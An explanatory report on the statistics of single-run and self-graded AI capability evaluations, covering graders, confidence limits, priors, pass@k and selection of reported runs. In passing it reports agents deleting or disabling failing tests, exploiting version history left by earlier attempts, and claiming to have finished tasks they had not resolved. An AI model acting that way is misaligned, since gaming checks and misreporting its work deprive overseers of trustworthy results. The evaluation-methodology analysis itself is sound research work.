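# Interpreting single-run and self-graded AI capability evaluations

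## The parts of an evaluation result

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The system attempts a task or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), and a person or program scores the result. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to judge what the model is good for and how dangerous it might be. A large share of published scores come from a single attempt at each task. In some cases, the developer or another of its models also did the scoring.

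Suppose a company asks its newest agent to reproduce the results of a published machine-learning paper. (An agent is a model that works in a loop, running commands and using other tools until it stops.) The agent gets the paper, a computer and twelve hours, and has to write all the code itself. It makes one attempt. A second model from the same company checks the code and its output against a list of requirements and marks the attempt as passed. The company then announces that its agent can reproduce machine-learning research.

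The case is invented, but its design is close to that of *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from 20 papers presented at a 2024 conference.

### From the task to the published number

A task is a piece of work together with the conditions for counting it as done. Writing those conditions can be most of the work in creating a task. For each paper in PaperBench, Starace and colleagues worked with one of its authors to divide the job of reproducing it into a tree of small requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. The agent never sees the tree and may not use the authors' code.

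The system that attempts the task includes the model, its harness, the wording of the prompt, and the time and money it can use. The harness is the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. The harness can greatly affect the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave Mistral's Devstral-2 the same 500 software tasks under two harnesses, and it solved 63.5% of them on average with one and 34.9% with the other. The prompts, tools, time and training that evaluators use to bring out a system's best performance are called elicitation, and a result always describes the system as elicited.

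An attempt is one try by a system at one task. It produces a transcript, which records everything the agent did, and an outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. The transcript can contain claims that don't match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. PaperBench addresses a similar problem. It reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine so that the grader can distinguish results the code produces from results the agent typed in.

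The next parts are the grader, which decides whether an attempt passed, and the arithmetic that turns its decisions into a score. PaperBench's grader gives a yes or no on each small requirement. A weighted average of those results becomes the score for each paper, and the headline figure is the average across papers. The company in the example left all this out and published only the word "passed", so a reader cannot tell how many earlier attempts it made and did not report. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that reporting only the best of several runs selects the luckiest one. The same is true of reporting a single attempt chosen after seeing the others.

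### Two meanings of "single run"

People use "single run" for two different things. One is a single attempt at a single task, usually a long and expensive one. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) survey several of these, including one in which an agent wrote a C compiler. They also add their own, in which they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. In this sample of one, the agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, with one avoidable piece of human help.

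A single run can also be one pass through a whole benchmark of several hundred tasks. Most researchers test coding agents this way, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. The resulting score comes from a large sample of tasks, but only one attempt at each.

In this report, an attempt means one try at one task, and a run means one attempt at every task in a benchmark. Anthropic's engineers call an attempt a "trial", and so does *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of ten governments and government bodies that work on AI measurement. The guide uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations.

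A single attempt at a task gives a yes or a no, and chance affects that result more than it affects the score from a run of 500 tasks, where good and bad luck on individual tasks largely cancel. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated such a run ten times for each of twelve configurations, the gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One run is therefore a fair guide to a system's average on those tasks, but a poor basis for claiming a two-point improvement. It also doesn't show whether the system would solve a particular task again.

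### Success, passes and two kinds of error

A true success is an attempt that meets the task's requirements, whether or not the grader accepts it. A pass is a favourable verdict from the grader. The two usually coincide. A false pass is a pass given to an attempt that was not a true success, and graders sometimes reject true successes too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score was 95% after researchers corrected the grading and some faulty tasks and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

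The success rate is the probability of true success on a task, or the average of that probability over a set of tasks, under stated conditions. If the company wiped the machine and restarted its agent on the same paper a thousand times, the share of attempts that truly reproduced the paper would be close to the success rate. The company has seen only one attempt, and the pass it received doesn't establish that the attempt truly reproduced the paper.

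Two errors can creep in here, and they behave differently. Say that the agent's success rate is 60%, and that the grader passes every true success but also lets through a quarter of the failures. Then the chance of a pass on any attempt is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70.

With ten attempts, the company might count six passes or eight. This is sampling error, chance variation that shrinks as the company adds attempts or questions. It is usually measured by the standard error. For pass-or-fail scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of passes and n is the number of independent results. At 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points for ten attempts and 1.4 points for a thousand. But the score over a thousand attempts stays around 70%, and the true rate is 60%. The ten-point gap is bias, an error in one direction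 that repeating the same test doesn't reduce, so more attempts only make the company more confident in the wrong score.

A benchmark score depends partly on chance, through both which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include and how the system happened to answer them. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and splits the score on each one into the system's average score on that question and a random remainder.

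Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, can remove the second part, but it can also change the average score. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, depending on the question. Its average score is then two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets a question right whenever its chance was above one half. That is true of three quarters of the questions, so the score rises from 67% to 75%. For anyone who plans to use the model at its ordinary temperature, the new score is steadier but too high.

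### Who or what does the marking

| Grader | How it decides | How a false pass can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares a short answer with a stored one | The stored answer is wrong and the system gives the same wrong answer |
| Unit tests | Run the code and compare its behaviour with what the task requires | The tests miss the fault, or the agent has tampered with them |
| Proof checker | Verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language | The formal statement differs from the theorem people had in mind |
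| Human expert | Reads or uses the work | The expert overlooks a defect |
| AI judge | A model compares the work with written criteria | The judge misreads the work or accepts a false account of it |

Answer keys are by far the most common scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, 17.1% used AI judges, and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching suits a benchmark like *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), whose 2,500 questions each have one known answer. It doesn't work for a repository full of code, so software benchmarks mostly use tests instead. In SWE-bench Verified, the source of the 500 tasks above, a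 fix counts as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

The company's task is harder to mark than either. Human experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench paper, so Starace and colleagues used an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per attempt. Measured against human experts' grades, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of items deserving a pass that it passed. A perfect judge scores 1, and random marking scored 0.49. The judge is accurate enough to be useful, but it could easily be wrong about any particular requirement.

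Another part of a result is the grader's connection to the system it marked. A result is self-graded when the grader is the same model, a closely related model or the system's developer. The connection is closest when the agent's own statement that it has finished serves as the verdict. Jarmak cites a set of trials in which one model submitted work every time, while an external check found that it had resolved 44% of the tasks. The next closest grader is a fresh copy of the same model, then a sibling from the same family, then an unrelated model, or an employee, of the same company. One benchmark can include several degrees of connection. PaperBench used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade both OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so of these two results only o1's was self-graded.

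Grading is independent when its errors are unrelated to those of the system under test. Organizational separation is only a rough proxy for this, since models from different companies may miss the same errors, and a judge may also favour writing that resembles its own. Independent graders can also be careless. Apple's reviewers had no stake in the iPhone experiment, but they approved an app whose sound switch did nothing.

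### Four explanations of a pass

The company judged that the agent passed. It would like the explanation to be that the agent can work out from a paper how to rebuild the paper's experiments, but the pass could have other explanations.

An agent may pass a test without having the ability being tested because it had access to the questions or answers, either in training or during the test. This is called contamination. Of the 646 runs behind the PaperBench results, 10 used barred material such as the original authors' code, and Starace and colleagues set those runs' scores to zero. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left on the machine. Those cases left traces, but an answer the model learned in training may leave none in the transcript.

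The passing grade may also be wrong. NAAIMES lists agents disabling or deleting failing tests as a common problem that evaluators should expect, and a careless judge can also pass a flawed attempt that involved no cheating.

The fourth possibility is luck. A lucky success is still a real success, but it gives less reason to expect the agent to succeed again. How much luck matters depends heavily on the system and the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another attempt at the same task. By contrast, *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of a computer-use agent over 50 tasks, in which 42 tasks received full credit every time, six never did, and only two varied. For that agent on those tasks, one attempt was nearly as informative as five. But a reader who sees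 only one attempt can't tell whether the system's results are that consistent.

Each of these explanations undermines a different step in the company's reasoning. If the grade was mistaken, there was no true success to explain. If the answer was leaked, the agent may well have succeeded, since a memorised answer to an exam question is still correct, but its success is not evidence of the ability. If the agent was lucky, it did succeed and has some ability, but its success rate is low. More than one explanation can also apply, as when an agent half remembers the original code, fills in the rest competently, and gets the benefit of the doubt from the judge on the part it got wrong.

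### What a pass is supposed to establish

Even if the success is real and there was no leak, "the agent can reproduce machine-learning research" might mean several things, and one pass supports some of them much better than others. The weakest reading is that the agent has an above-zero chance of reproducing this paper under these conditions. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a one-off success can be informative about feasibility but reveal little about a typical attempt. Predicting a typical attempt requires knowing the success rate, and one pass leaves very wide confidence limits around it.

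The success rate needs a precise definition, because it depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a coding agent, DeepSWE-preview, that solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt (pass@1). With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). Someone who can check the work and discard failures may care about pass@5, but someone who has to rely on every attempt needs pass^5.

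*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate either, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

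The next part is the broad ability, such as "mathematical reasoning" or "research", which nobody observes directly. Bean and colleagues describe how a benchmark's makers choose a task to represent the ability, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for that claim. Disputes about AI results are often about whether the score supports the claim. For example, Kapoor and colleagues discuss a C compiler in which enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics of the same program saw something well short of what a competent compiler engineer would deliver.

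Once the quantity is fixed, a result can sometimes provide a bound on it. Under stated assumptions, the quantity is no smaller than a lower bound and no larger than an upper bound. Replication, which means repeating an evaluation with the same setup or with a different team, setup or set of questions, can test some of those assumptions. If the company's single pass was a true success obtained without a leak, the chance of reproducing that one paper is above zero, but estimating how far above requires reasoning about probability.

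## What one pass says about the success rate

Suppose the company's grader is perfect, so every pass is a true success, and its agent had no access to the answers. The only remaining problem is chance. How much can we infer from the single pass about p, the agent's success rate on that paper?

The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), can't measure the uncertainty in a single pass. The observed share of passes is 100%, so the formula gives √(1 × 0/1) = 0, as if the company had measured p perfectly. Ten passes in ten attempts would also give zero. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to averages of many independent results, which roughly follow a bell curve, and not to one result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, applied the formula to a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and got some error bars of zero width and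 others that ran outside the range from 0 to 100%. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

### The lowest rate that fits the result

A better method works backwards from the possible values of p. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of n passes in n attempts is pⁿ. An agent with a 2% success rate would pass its only attempt one time in fifty. That could happen, but it is unlikely enough to make 2% a poor explanation of the pass. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate left satisfies

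pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

After one pass in one attempt, the lower limit on the success rate is 5% at 95% confidence. This is called the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limit. For failures, if the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the highest success rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts (n) | If all passed, p is at least | If all failed, p is at most | Rule of three, 3/n |
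|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | no use |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The first few passes raise the limit the most. Four more passes after the first raise it by 50 percentage points, but raising it from 90% to 95% takes 30 passes. A customer who needs an agent that works 99 times in 100 would have to see 299 attempts without a failure. Allowing one failure increases the number of attempts needed to show a rate of at least 95% from 59 to 93.

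For mixed results, with x passes in n attempts, the lower limit is the 5th percentile of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its lower limit is 2.5% after one pass in one attempt and 69% after ten passes in ten attempts, so it matters which version an evaluator has used.

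The "95%" describes how often the method is right. If a thousand companies each test an agent once, and every agent has a true success rate of 4%, about 40 agents will pass. Their companies will wrongly conclude that the rate is at least 5%. The other 960 companies will get a lower limit of zero, which is correct but uninformative. The method is therefore wrong 4% of the time, within the 5% that a 95% limit allows. But if companies publish only when their agent passes, every published limit will be wrong.

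### The rule of three

The last column of the table approximates the third. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 becomes p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%. The rule also works when every attempt passes. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) gives the interval as 0 to 3/n for all failures and 1 − 3/n to 1 for all passes. The approximation is accurate for about 30 or more attempts. With ten attempts the interval is four percentage points too wide, and with three or fewer it rules out nothing.

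The rule is popular in medicine, where researchers often have to judge the risk of a complication that no patient in a trial has suffered. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, Hanley and Lippman-Hand argued in 1983 that the absence of such events doesn't prove the risk is zero. Likewise, an AI system that has failed every attempt at a task may still be able to do it occasionally. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates how often such a system would record no successes. With a true success rate of 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row and about a 0.7% chance of failing a thousand times in a row. So 299 straight failures support the claim that the rate is below 1%, which is true in this case, but not the claim that the system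 can't do the task.

### Adding a prior

The company may find 5% absurdly low, because its agent succeeded on its only attempt and most people would guess that it will probably succeed again. Bayesian statistics can turn that guess into a number, but this requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each value of p was before the attempt.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. A pass is twice as likely at a rate of 80% as at 40%, so after one pass the plausibility of each rate is proportional to the rate itself. The probability that p lies below some value x is then x². Setting x² = 0.05 gives a 5th percentile of 22%, and the mean is 2/3. The general formula for the mean after s successes in n attempts is

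(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It works as if the evaluator had seen one success and one failure before starting.

The exact lower limit of 5% and the Bayesian lower limit of 22% have different guarantees. The exact limit is too high at most 5% of the time, whatever the true success rate is. The Bayesian limit has the same error rate only as an average over systems whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an agent with a true rate of 20%, the Bayesian limit is too high whenever the agent passes its one attempt, which happens 20% of the time. The exact limit's stronger guarantee makes it very cautious. Among agents whose success rates are evenly spread and who pass their only attempt, just one in 400 has a true rate below 5%.

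Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide in practice and recommend either Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, an approximation that works well in small samples. Their main simulations drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. In simulated populations where models mostly did well or mostly did badly, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual error bars. Their recommendation is reasonable for a best guess at p, but someone claiming that a success rate is *at least* some value should still use the exact limit, because the reader may not share the prior.

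With a uniform prior, the 5th percentile after n passes is 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which equals the exact limit after n + 1 passes, so the prior has the same effect as one extra pass. That makes little difference after 59 passes, but after one pass the prior has as much effect as the evidence. Other priors can have a much larger effect. The next table uses a pessimistic prior, equivalent to one earlier success and nine failures, and an optimistic prior, equivalent to nine successes and one failure.

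| Prior | Mean before testing | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 59 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| Uniform | 50% | 67% | 92% | 98% |
| Optimistic | 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

After one pass, the pessimist's and the optimist's estimates of the success rate still differ by 73 percentage points. Anyone who says that a single success shows a system to be reliable is mostly relying on what they already believed about it.

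That opinion can be well founded. Suppose the consistent computer-use agent in *cua-speedrun* passes a task picked at random from its 50. If it always completes the 42 tasks it completed in every run, and half the time completes each of the two whose results varied, then 42 of every 43 passes come from tasks it always completes, and one pass is good evidence that its success rate on that task is near 100%. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the earlier runs, and a developer announcing the first success on a new kind of task has no such record.

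*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes making the Bayesian calculation the standard way to report scores, replacing pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If every system makes the same number of attempts, the calculation with a uniform prior ranks them exactly as their plain averages do, so its advantage over them is that it also gives the uncertainty. In the paper's tests on simulated data and competition mathematics, the method reached a stable ranking with fewer attempts than pass@k.

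### Comparing two rates

It is possible to measure what the pass itself contributes without choosing a prior. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of a result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. An agent with a 90% success rate passes a single attempt with probability 0.9, and an agent with a 30% rate with probability 0.3. The ratio is

0.9/0.3 = 3,

so the pass favours the higher rate by three to one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the higher one a probability of 75%. Someone who had given it 20% should move to 43%, and would still bet on the lower rate.

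A failure would have been more informative. Its probability is 0.1 if the success rate is 90% and 0.7 if it is 30%, so it would favour 30% by seven to one. A pass is strong evidence only against rates near zero. It favours 90% over 1% by ninety to one, but it can never favour any rate over 50% by more than two to one, since even a perfect agent passes only twice as often as one that succeeds half the time.

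When attempts are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a short series can settle a question on which a single attempt gives little evidence. Three passes favour a 90% success rate over a 30% one by 27 to one, and ten passes by about 59,000 to one.

### When the pass may be one of several attempts

All of this assumes that the company would have reported the attempt whatever the result. Suppose instead that it made up to ten attempts and announced a pass if it got one. Jarmak's warning about reporting the best of several runs applies here, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. The chance of at least one pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and setting this to 0.05 gives a lower limit of

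p = 1 − 0.95^(1/k).

With k = 1 the limit is 5%, as before. With three attempts it is 1.7%, with ten 0.5%, and with a hundred 0.05%. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty has a 40% chance of giving its developer at least one pass to report after ten attempts. If the developer allows unlimited attempts and stops when the agent passes, the limit falls to zero, because any system with some chance of success will pass eventually.

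The likelihood ratio shrinks even more. With ten attempts, a 90% agent is almost certain to pass at least once, but a 30% agent also does so 97% of the time. The announcement then favours the higher rate by only 1.03 to one, so a reader who can't rule out nine unreported failures learns almost nothing about which rate is right.

If the company disclosed that the agent passed exactly one of ten attempts, the lower limit would still be 0.5%, but the upper limit would be 39%, so the reader would know that the agent usually fails. When the company publishes only the pass, the success rate could be as high as 100%.

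Successful runs can be selected without anyone meaning to hide the failures. Engineers may treat the first few attempts as debugging, or restart an agent that seems stuck. Selection can also happen across tasks. If a laboratory tries its model once on each of a hundred open problems and has a 1% chance with each, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. The solution is real and may be valuable, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on the next problem. Readers need to know the total number of attempts and the rule, fixed in advance, for which ones count.

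### Twelve attempts at a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, published a result on December 1, 2026 that is small enough to work through with these formulas. The institute had built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks) that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its designers left no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

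Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. Each run was an attempt at the same network, Zero Energy, although EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) makes them sound like different tests. The figures are therefore good evidence of the models' success rates on Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence of their success rates on other networks.

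For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 passes, the exact lower limit is 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. The rule of three gives 75%, and a uniform prior gives a mean of 93%. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 passes give a limit of 76%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth attempt, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving that attempt out is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with how the attempt was going. However, slow attempts are exposed to faults for longer and may also be more likely to fail. Counting the attempt as a failure lowers the limit to 66%, which is still above half.

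Twelve straight passes rule out low success rates, but they don't distinguish a good rate from an excellent one. They are about three times as likely at a 99% success rate as at 90%, since (0.99/0.90)¹² ≈ 3.1. A single pass gives about the same ratio between 90% and 30%. The passes also don't show which Astra model succeeds more often. The two models differed clearly in speed and cost: GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

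The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is a small example of selection, because it describes the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts. That attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median attempt took almost three times as long.

How much we can conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many attempts it made. Twelve failures would put its success rate below 22%, but three would put it only below 63%. Either limit would apply only to the model as the institute ran it. Thesis9 notes the institute's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts.

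The conditions also matter for the two models that succeeded. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the range required. That judgement about their abilities is separate from the 78%, which is a limit on one success rate under those conditions. On a network without the extra access, the true rate could be lower than 78%. The institute plans to separate the two cases in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

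## What repeating an evaluation adds

The company that tested its agent on one machine-learning paper could have the agent attempt it a hundred more times. Like the Astra models' attempts at a single network, these runs would give a more precise success rate for that task but leave the rate on other tasks almost as uncertain as before.

There are three ways to repeat the evaluation. The company could run the agent again on the same paper with the same settings, which measures how much its results vary. It could ask an outside team to run the agent on that paper, which also tests whether the result depended on the company's own prompts, tools or bookkeeping. Or it could run the agent on new papers of the same kind, which tests whether the agent's success extends beyond the original paper.

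### How far more runs can help

Miller's split of each score into an average for that question and a random remainder leads to a formula for the variance of a benchmark score, which is the square of its standard error. With n questions and K attempts at each,

variance = (V + W/K)/n.

V measures how much the system's success rate differs from question to question, so it is large when the system usually succeeds on some questions and almost always fails on others. W measures how much its results vary on the same question, and is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. Adding runs shrinks W/K towards zero but does not change V, while adding questions shrinks both parts.

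In Miller's worked example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Suppose the company's agent has the same spread of success rates across machine-learning papers, and the company wants its average success rate over all of them. One attempt at one paper estimates that average with a standard error of 50 percentage points. Ten attempts at the same paper reduce the error to 32 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 29. One attempt at each of ten different papers reduces it to 16.

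The repeated runs of 500 software tasks by Bjarnason and colleagues allow an estimate of both parts for a real agent. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the harness that its developers had used to train it. Its ten scores ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.5 points. Those 1.5 points come from the agent's varying answers, since the tasks never changed. The total standard error of a single run comes from the usual formula, √(0.344 × 0.656/500), which is 2.1 points. Variances add, so the part due to the choice of tasks is

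√(2.12² − 1.5²) ≈ 1.5 points,

and the total standard error for the average of ten runs is

√(1.5² + 1.5²/10) ≈ 1.6 points.

The reduction from 2.1 points to 1.6 required ten times the computing cost. The table compares this with spending the same money on more tasks. The rows with more than 500 tasks are hypothetical, based on the assumption that the new tasks resemble the old ones.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for all similar tasks |
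|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

One attempt at each of 1,000 tasks would give a slightly better estimate of the agent's general success rate than ten attempts at each of 500, with a fifth as many attempts. But somebody has to write the other 500 tasks, and for a benchmark like PaperBench that can cost more than running the agent.

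The two right-hand columns correspond to NIST's benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. If a developer only wants to know whether a change improved the agent on these 500 tasks, ten runs make the error very small. For generalized accuracy, repetition helps even less when an agent is consistent from run to run. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in its better harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Ten runs reduce its total standard error only from 2.2 points to 1.9.

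### Why the same setup gives different scores

In theory, setting the temperature to zero makes a model give the same output every time, and some evaluators do this to avoid paying for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still differed, because hardware rounding and the way servers group requests caused small differences that the agents magnified.

Two runs of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at temperature zero attempted the same fix to Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run proposed searching for a particular class, and the other proposed checking the source code. The first run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. An agent's later steps depend on everything it has already written, so a trivial difference in wording can determine whether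 it succeeds.

Setting the temperature to zero to make runs more repeatable can also change the average score, as Miller warned. In a minimal harness, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation between runs stayed at 1.0 point.

How many runs it takes to compare two agents depends on the size of the difference, Δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

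2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, that is 9 runs for a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement. A ten-point improvement may be detectable with a single run.

The formula covers only the variation between runs. Running each agent nine times can show that one is better on these 500 tasks, but the choice of tasks may still have favoured it. A paired comparison takes the difference between two agents' scores on each task, then averages the differences. This removes some of the error from the choice of tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both agents' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the error from the choice of questions "data noise" and the error from varying answers "prediction noise", and finds that pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller.

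The benefit depends on how much the agents struggle with the same tasks. For example, suppose two agents both vary as much as DeepSWE-preview, and their measured scores differ by two points after nine runs each. If their success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the choice of tasks could easily explain the gap. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard error is 1.0 points and the difference is just statistically significant. Two versions of one agent may well be that similar, but agents from different companies may not be.

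Single runs can also put systems in the wrong order. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times to compare strategies for getting a model to reason, such as having it explore several lines of thought. On a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Running each strategy once would therefore fail to show the better one winning nearly one time in four. If the differences between runs follow a bell curve, comparing averages of three runs would give the right order about 90% of the time, and averages of ten runs about 99%.

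### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent that scores 34.4% might solve the same third of the tasks on every run, or a different third each time. Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases. Pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k attempts) summarise the results.

An evaluator with ten attempts at a task doesn't need to pick five of them to estimate pass@5. It is more precise to consider every possible choice of five. If c of m attempts succeeded,

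pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten. If eight of the ten succeeded, every choice includes at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 56 of the choices consist entirely of successes, so pass^5 is 22%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks.

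DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, both figures would have been 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard for it, with a success rate of 34.4%, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual results fall between these extremes. On 37.4% of tasks, the difference between pass@5 and pass^5, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single run on those tasks depends partly on luck.

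Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. These labels are reasonable for a given k, but neither figure is a fixed limit on what the agent can do, because pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall as k increases. A comparison of two systems therefore has to use the same k.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows that extra runs add less as k grows. Epoch is a research group that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, and FrontierMath is its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In 32 runs on 290 of the problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% in an average run and 46% at least once. Doubling the number of runs from one to two raised the share solved at least once by 5.4 percentage points, but doubling from 16 to 32 raised it by only 1.5. Epoch guessed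 that this share would level off below 50%.

As a check, Epoch picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that a modest number of extra attempts would have solved many more problems, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 had no chance of solving them. In Epoch's example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would solve the whole problem in about one in a thousand attempts, and would have an 88% chance of failing 132 times in a row.

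Pass@k is informative here because FrontierMath answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@5 of 76% and a pass@32 of more than 99.9%.

### When the grader varies too

Bjarnason and colleagues scored every attempt with the same automated tests. When an AI model does the grading, its verdicts can also change between runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, whose 95 tasks require an agent to find and use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The average was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

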